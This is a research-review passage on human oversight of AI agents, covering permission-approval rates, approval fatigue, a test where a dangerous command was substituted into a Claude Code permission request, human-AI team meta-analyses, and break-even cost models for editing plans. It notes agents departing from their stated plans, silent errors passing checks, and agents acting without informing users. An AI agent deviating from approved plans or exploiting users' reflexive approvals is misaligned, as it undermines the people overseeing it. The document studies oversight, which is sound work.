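According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of plans. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a request to run one command. But the rejected plans may include some that users sent back because they had changed their minds or wanted to add something, so the figure doesn't show how well users identify flawed plans.

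About 62% of users had also avoided permission requests, either by turning off the checks or by telling the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscriptions. In this mode, software reviews the agent's actions. Future figures on approval will be harder to interpret because many people will simply keep the default.

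*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on developer interviews by Dhanorkar and Passi that help explain why people check less. Experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time, but agents often depart from their plans, and the silent errors in *Looks Fine to Me* passed every required check.

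*Looks Fine to Me* also includes interviews with 12 regular AI users, held before its experiment. One described checking the system's work at first, then handing over more once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others deliberately checked less when a task was unimportant or they were short of time. Another became more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist, saying this "snapped me out of it". Some didn't notice they had stopped checking until a failure like this.

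### Earned trust or habit

People may approve more of an agent's requests because they have learned that it is reliable, or because they have stopped reading the requests. In February 2026, Anthropic described the growing use of automatic approval as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust", but in August it wrote that many users were probably approving requests "reflexively". Both interpretations supported Anthropic's case against asking users to approve every action, so independent evidence would be especially useful.

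The approval rate doesn't show how well a user catches harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are harmful. A user who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A user who rejects 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but will stop only about one of the harmful ones.

There is some evidence that people who delegate more have good reason to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When users seemed to be experts in the task, each of their messages led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. Sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise ended in a verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. When something went wrong, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in a verified success, compared with 4% of novices'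 sessions.

This result fits the finding in *Looks Fine to Me* that better programmers fixed more silent errors. But it concerns users' knowledge of the task, not their experience with the agent, and its study did not measure whether users read what they approved. Claude rated the users' expertise and the sessions' success from transcripts, and it treated being corrected by the user as one sign of expertise. Passing tests was one sign of success, so a session with a silent error could count as a success.

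The strongest evidence that users approve requests out of habit comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through the session, the experiment replaced the on-screen text of one ordinary permission request with that of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

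The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of decline approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the low overall figure, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have brought a habit of approving requests from their normal work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared about files that weren't theirs. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission requests.

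The decline could also partly reflect earned trust, since users who have seen 50 harmless requests can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless. But users who still read the requests would have had a good chance of noticing a clearly dangerous command, so the experiment suggests that many had stopped reading, whatever their reason.

A user who trusts an agent because it has done well may start approving quickly, then keep doing so out of habit after it gets a harder task. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent and find its rare failures harder to notice. The argument is plausible, but they did not compare agents with different levels of reliability in their fieldwork.

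To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know which requests were harmful and how the same people respond over time:

| Measurement | Expected if people have earned trust | Expected if approval is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of harmful requests | Much lower than for harmless ones | About as high as for harmless ones |
| Time spent on unusual or risky requests | Longer than on routine ones | About the same |
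| Approval after the user finds an error | Lower for similar actions until the agent does well again | Unchanged, or lower only briefly |
| Approval when the agent starts an unfamiliar kind of work | Lower at first | Unchanged |

Usage logs could already provide the time people spend on each request. The other measurements need more care because an error affects trust only once the user learns of it, and a log may not record when that happened.

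An experiment that varies the agent's reliability could best show whether users approve more requests over time because they learn from the agent's record or because approving becomes a habit. New users who consent could work on their own projects for several weeks, some with an agent that rarely makes visible mistakes and others with one that makes them regularly. At random points, both groups would see fake requests that look dangerous but do nothing. If people learn from the agent's record, approval of ordinary requests should rise faster with the reliable agent. If approval rises just as fast with the error-prone agent, and people in both groups accept the fake requests, habit would be the better explanation.

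## When a person and an agent together do better than either alone

A person working with an AI system can do better than the person would alone. If the team also does better than the AI would alone, researchers call this complementary performance. If the team does better than the person but not the AI, the AI has helped the person, but leaving the whole task to the AI would have worked at least as well.

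Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an earlier experiment that produced both outcomes with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The advice helped people in both tasks, but the team outperformed the AI alone only in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

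In the plan-then-execute experiment, even people who could both edit the agent's plans and approve its actions did not do significantly better than the agent alone. The experiment can't show whether the agent helped people, because nobody did the tasks without it.

### Results from hundreds of experiments

The 2024 analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Few of them involved generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the work for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' *g*, with 95% intervals:

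| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The analyses share few studies, so their agreement makes these findings more credible.

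The evidence on complementary performance is more limited, because only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer analysis also tested the AI alone. Every score includes some luck, so the higher of the two solo scores tends to be a little too high, which slightly biases the comparison against the teams. Without eight outlying experiments, the average loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains significant.

Results in the 2024 analysis varied widely with the task and with whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams did worse than the better of the two when people chose between fixed options (−0.27). They did better than either alone when people created something, such as a text or an image (0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. Teams also did better than both members when the person was better alone (0.46), but much worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (−0.54).

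In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a user does when approving a plan. The losses on decision tasks are therefore probably the better guide to how well a user and agent perform when the user only approves the plan. Co-planning is a creative task because the user helps write the plan, so the possible gains on creative tasks are probably the better guide there.

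In the 2026 analysis, teams did better by both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a point in favour of tools such as Cocoa, which let users assign steps to themselves. But the experiments that divided the task this way may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons.

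AI agents also did most of the work in the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they called a sanity check.

### A team that beat both

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, report an exception to the average. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they had to order the right amount of stock without knowing future demand. A standard formula could recommend an order, and an LLM could follow or override the formula. The table gives the average profit, scaled so that results from different games are comparable:

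| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| The LLM, using the formula | 0.482 |
| A person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A person who saw the LLM's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| The LLM, with guidance from a person every four rounds | 0.464 |

People who saw the LLM's recommendation before each order did significantly better than both the LLM alone and people who had only the formula. Their input helped most when the LLM was wrong about the situation, for example when it failed to detect that an order was lost.

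People who gave guidance every four rounds did no better than the LLM alone. Their role was similar to that of a user who approves a plan and then lets the agent work, while the most successful group was more like users who approve each action. But participants in the game made the same kind of decision repeatedly, so they could learn from earlier rounds. A user who asks an agent to book a dentist appointment and then a TV repair has less chance to learn from one task to the next.

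### Checking a claim step by step

The fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues tested whether people make better use of AI advice when they go through the same steps as the AI. The 233 participants judged ten claims, each split by the AI into three parts. One claim was that a trade agreement is a treaty, that it extends the world trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization has joined it.

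Participants read passages from Wikipedia and gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The researchers chose claims so that the AI was right on seven of the ten. The table shows how often the final answers were right, with the last two columns averaged from the results for each claim:

| What participants did | All claims | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's answer | 71% | 86% | 34% |
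| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's answer and steps | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Judged each part, then saw the AI's answer and steps | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Judged each part and rated the passages, then saw the AI's answer and steps | 62% | 74% | 32% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time, so only the group with the simplest procedure matched it.

He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. Compared with the simplest procedure, it raised accuracy from 9% to 26% on one of the three misleading claims and from 59% to 63% on another, but lowered it from 33% to 15% on the third, with no gain on average.

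The benefit is clearer in comparison with people who saw the AI's steps without judging the parts themselves. They were right on 24% of the misleading claims, compared with 34% for those who judged each part first. Seeing the steps may have made wrong answers more convincing, and judging the parts first seems to have offset this. But people who judged each part also did worse when the AI was right, perhaps because their own mistake on one part led them to reject correct advice.

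Among participants who judged the steps, the half who judged them more accurately reached the right final answer 70% of the time, compared with 58% for the other half. The more accurate half were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they had been wrong and the AI was right (0.59 compared with 0.41), but no better at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong (0.56 compared with 0.55). Their accuracy on the steps may simply be a sign of skill at fact-checking, and even they only matched the AI alone.

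Rating the passages was meant to make people think harder about the evidence. It made the task more mentally demanding, and the group that rated passages had the worst results.

### Agents working with simulated and real users

Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, tested agents on longer tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a paper, and analysing a table of data. The user and the agent could message each other and edit a shared document without taking turns.

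In the first test, GPT-4o played the user and had notes on preferences and other information that the agent lacked. The table shows the results for an agent that also ran on GPT-4o and decided at each point whether to act, send a message or wait. Quality runs from 0 to 1 and covers only finished tasks:

| Task | Finished, agent alone | Finished, with user | Quality, agent alone | Quality, with user |
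|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 87.3% | 73.5% | 0.591 | 0.667 |
| Related work | 96.0% | 97.0% | 0.583 | 0.658 |
| Data analysis | 99.1% | 89.1% | 0.408 | 0.434 |

The teams produced better work when they finished, but on two tasks they finished less often. If unfinished tasks count as zero, the average score for trips is 0.52 for the agent alone and 0.49 with a user, and for data analysis it is 0.40 alone and 0.39 with a user. Only the related-work task still shows a gain, from 0.56 to 0.64. Both versions had a limit of 30 steps, and agents in the teams wasted some of theirs by ignoring messages or repeating actions.

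In the second test, 99 real users took part in 150 sessions, all of which produced a finished result. The users preferred the joint result to what an agent produced alone in 86% of the trip plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the related-work sections.

These are large margins, but participants were judging work they had helped to produce. The teams also had more information, because the agent working alone received only the original request and not what the user mentioned later. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so the study can't show complementary performance.

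The teams did well even though the agents often communicated badly. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the real sessions and 80% of the simulated ones. For example, agents worked without telling the user what they were doing, or finished without saying so. In 40% of the real sessions, agents lost track of the situation and did things like ask a question the user had already answered.

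Real users made up for these failures by making sure the task got done, but this took effort. In the related-work task, they often had to direct the agent step by step, and their average satisfaction was only 3.06 out of 5. Simulated users were worse at making up for the failures, which is a reason for caution about tests such as *HAS-Bench* (2026), in which GPT-4.1 simulates the user.

A better experience doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), 40 pairs of people researched topics and wrote reports. LLM assistants made the work feel less demanding and improved teamwork, but they didn't necessarily improve the reports.

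### How often plans must be wrong for editing to pay

Whether users should edit plans depends on how often the plans are flawed. Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's plans is flawed. Editing raises the success rate on flawed plans by *g* and lowers it on good plans by *h*. (This *g* is a change in the success rate, not Hedges' *g*.) Editing improves the average result if:

`p × g > (1 − p) × h`

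Solving for *p* gives the break-even point:

`p > h ÷ (g + h)`

The success rates in the plan-then-execute experiment give rough values for *g* and *h*. When the agent carried out the plan alone, editing raised success on the currency task from 0 to 0.10. On the three good plans, it lowered success by 0.20, 0.06 and 0.03, an average of about 0.097. With these values, editing would raise average success only if more than about 49% of plans were flawed.

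The currency task is a favourable example, because editing lowered success on the other two flawed plans. The average *g* across all three is about −0.033. On that estimate, editing never produces a net gain, however many plans are flawed.

The answer changes again if users also approve each action:

| Estimate | *g* | *h* | Share of flawed plans above which editing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone, currency task only | 0.10 | 0.097 | 49% |
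| Agent acts alone, all three flawed plans | −0.033 | 0.097 | None |
| User approves actions, all three flawed plans | 0.087 | 0.030 | 26% |

These figures only illustrate the method. There were just three plans of each kind, and most of the differences were not significant. Leaving out the alarm task, where editing did the most harm, would lower the first threshold from 49% to 31%.

In the fact-checking experiment, judging each part raised accuracy by about 0.004 over the simplest procedure when the AI was wrong, and lowered it by 0.068 when the AI was right. By the same calculation, judging each part would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 94% of the time, which is too often for anyone to use it.

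### The user's time and the cost of mistakes

The break-even formula treats every failure as equally bad and the user's time as free. A fuller version includes both:

`p × g × F > (1 − p) × h × S + T`

*F* is the cost of a failure that a flawed plan causes, *S* is the cost of a failure that the user causes by spoiling a good plan, and *T* is the cost of the user's time.

For small tasks, the extra time a person spends can be reason enough to leave the work to the agent. He and colleagues paid people who edited plans and approved actions for ten more minutes over the six tasks than people who left everything to the agent. The first group averaged about 0.13 more correct results per person. That is roughly 77 minutes for each additional correct result, or about £10 at the study's rate of £8.10 an hour. The ten minutes are an estimate, and the gain may be due to chance. Still, few people would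 spend that long to get an alarm right, though they might for a 10,000-euro trade.

Unequal costs push the other way. If time is free, the break-even point depends on how much worse it is to miss a flaw than to spoil a good plan:

| Cost of a missed flaw, compared with a spoiled plan | Break-even, agent acts alone (currency task) | Break-even, user approves actions |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 49% | 26% |
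| 10 times as high | 9% | 3% |
| 100 times as high | 1% | 0.3% |

If a missed flaw means losing money for good and a plan spoiled by editing only means trying again, editing can be worthwhile even when flawed plans are rare, as long as users catch at least some of the flaws. But the average effect of editing across the three flawed plans was negative, so higher stakes would only make editing more harmful. Editing can also introduce a costly error, for example if the user deletes a step that checks the recipient's account number.

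With one irreversible action, it may be best to ignore the rest of the plan and check only that action. Take an invented task with 50 actions, one of which is a bank transfer. Once in 100 tasks, the agent sends the money to the wrong account, which costs the user £500. Suppose that users stop 13.6% of these wrong transfers, the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected in the Claude Code experiment. Checking the transfer then saves an average of:

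`0.01 × 0.136 × £500 = £0.68`

If the check takes 15 seconds, it costs about 3p at the same hourly rate and saves about 20 times that, even with a user who misses most errors. Wrongly stopping a correct transfer would add a little to the cost. But if the user has to approve all 50 actions, the cost rises to £1.69, which is more than the check saves unless some of the other actions can also do serious harm. Frequent requests may also make users less careful. If they stopped only 5% of the wrong transfers, which was the rejection rate late in the Claude Code sessions, the saving would fall to £0.25.

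### As agents make fewer mistakes

Better agents write fewer flawed plans, which makes editing less worthwhile if nothing else changes. In the AMBIPOM study, the share of faulty plans fell from 25.5% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2.5% with GPT-5-mini. If users approve actions and all failures are equally bad, editing breaks even when 26% of plans are faulty, which is very close to the GPT-3.5 Turbo rate and far above the GPT-5-mini rate. At 2.5%, editing would lower the success rate by about 2.7 percentage points, and it would become worthwhile only if a missed flaw were about 14 times as bad as a spoiled plan.

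This is a rough guide, because the AMBIPOM questions differ from the everyday tasks that *g* and *h* come from. Both values would probably change too. The remaining flaws may be harder to see, which would lower *g*, and people might learn to leave good plans alone, which would lower *h*. If *h* fell to zero, editing could no longer make the average result worse, although it would still take time.

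Better agents also make complementary performance harder to achieve, because the team has to beat a stronger agent. In the 2024 analysis, teams lost most when the AI was the better performer. The user's most lasting advantage may be knowledge that even a more capable agent has to ask for, such as whether the user would rather phone Maria.

None of these estimates comes from people working with the newest models. He and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their planning agent, and Shao and colleagues used GPT-4o with real users. Baek and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, on their stock-ordering problems. *AutoAnalysis* used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, but only to read the papers and extract the results. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review usually takes months, so it will be some time before it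 can include many studies of models that new.
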